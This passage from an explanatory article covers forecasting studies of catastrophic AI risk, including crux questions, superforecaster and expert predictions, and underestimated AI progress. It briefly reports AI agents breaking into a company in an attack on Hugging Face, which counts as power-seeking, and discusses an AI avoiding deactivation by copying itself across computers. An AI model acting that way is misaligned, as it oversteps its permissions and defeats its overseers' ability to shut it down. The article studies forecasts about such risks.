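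Some events would alarm the sceptics much more, but they thought these events very unlikely. For example, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they gave that about a 0.2% chance. People with very low forecasts can't consistently expect to change them much. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

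### Whether any cruxes have resolved

The deadline for the cruxes is 2030, and most are still unresolved. METR doesn't appear to have concluded that any AI has all three abilities described in the best crux. Its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face didn't test whether the agents could survive a determined attempt to remove them.

People might not agree on when that crux has resolved. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study asked what an AI would have to do to avoid deactivation. A program can fairly easily start new copies of itself when someone switches one off, but breaking into secured private computers and running across them is much harder.

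Another crux is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it has shown at least one instance of "power-seeking behavior". This has arguably happened already, since OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The shutdown would count if the research model cost that much and if breaking into a company to get information is power-seeking, which people could reasonably dispute.

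In 2023 the median sceptic gave this crux a 5% chance of happening, and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. If it has happened, it surprised the sceptics more, but by their own forecasts they should hardly change their minds. Their median probability of catastrophe was 0.2% if the event happened and 0.12% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 30% if it happened and about 18% if it didn't. The groups would therefore be about 30 points apart if the event happened, compared with about 18 if it didn't. Participants spent only about ten minutes on these forecasts, which may not match how the same people reacted in 2026.

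### Faster progress and physical limits

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores in 2025.

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of forecasts predicted far slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. Since then, some of the panel's forecasts have looked too low within weeks.

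One example is a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

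In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. On 8 May, METR estimated the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes.

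The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts. They expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at this success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. They also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts raised their estimate less, from 7.86 to 8.06.

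Proponents can fairly say that people who were wrong about the speed of AI deserve less trust about its dangers, but a sceptic can accept much faster progress without changing their mind about what AI could physically do. Most of the superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament. Their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% during the tournament. When the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, their median rose only to 1%. The AI experts said 6% on the same assumption.

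The 2023 participants also agreed about much of the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Several sceptics argued that robots would take longer to develop than intelligence, and that some important tasks would still need people.

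A programming test provides almost no evidence about those claims. Cotra and Lee agreed to watch the number and quality of robots, which would provide more.

Faster progress should still worry sceptics whose main argument was that 2100 is too soon. One of them, James, said his view would be very different for the 22nd century or later, because it would take time for such an AI to be built, become misaligned and try to kill everyone. If powerful AI arrives thirty years earlier than he expected, there are thirty more years before 2100 for the slow physical steps to happen. Sceptics who think those steps are impossible don't have this reason to change their view.

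### Different outlooks and small groups

The two groups seem to disagree much less over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being because of AI.

| Median chance that one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
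| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Many of the sceptics predicted a long delay, not permanent safety, so a crux that resolves by 2030 can't provide much evidence about whether they are right about the 23rd century.

These numbers reflect broader outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. These outlooks affect both how much evidence people want and how they interpret it. When the researchers asked about a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy by 2070, ten of the 22 participants said it would make existential catastrophe more likely and eight said less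 likely. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI.

Resolving several cruxes might still narrow the disagreement substantially, even though resolving one would not. If ten independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of it. The real figure would probably be lower, since many of the questions overlap and few would close as much of the gap as the best one. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which is a serious omission because several events did come at once in 2026.

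The study was also small, and with 11 people in a group, the median is one person's forecast. The organisers picked participants who disagreed strongly, so people with intermediate views, who might have responded more to evidence, were mostly missing. Superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter-term questions (open for 214 days on average in one large comparison), and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

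The gap matters less for some decisions than for others. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the later study thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That is a good argument for spending more on safety research, but it is much less convincing for a costly measure such as halting AI development, where it matters a great deal whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%.
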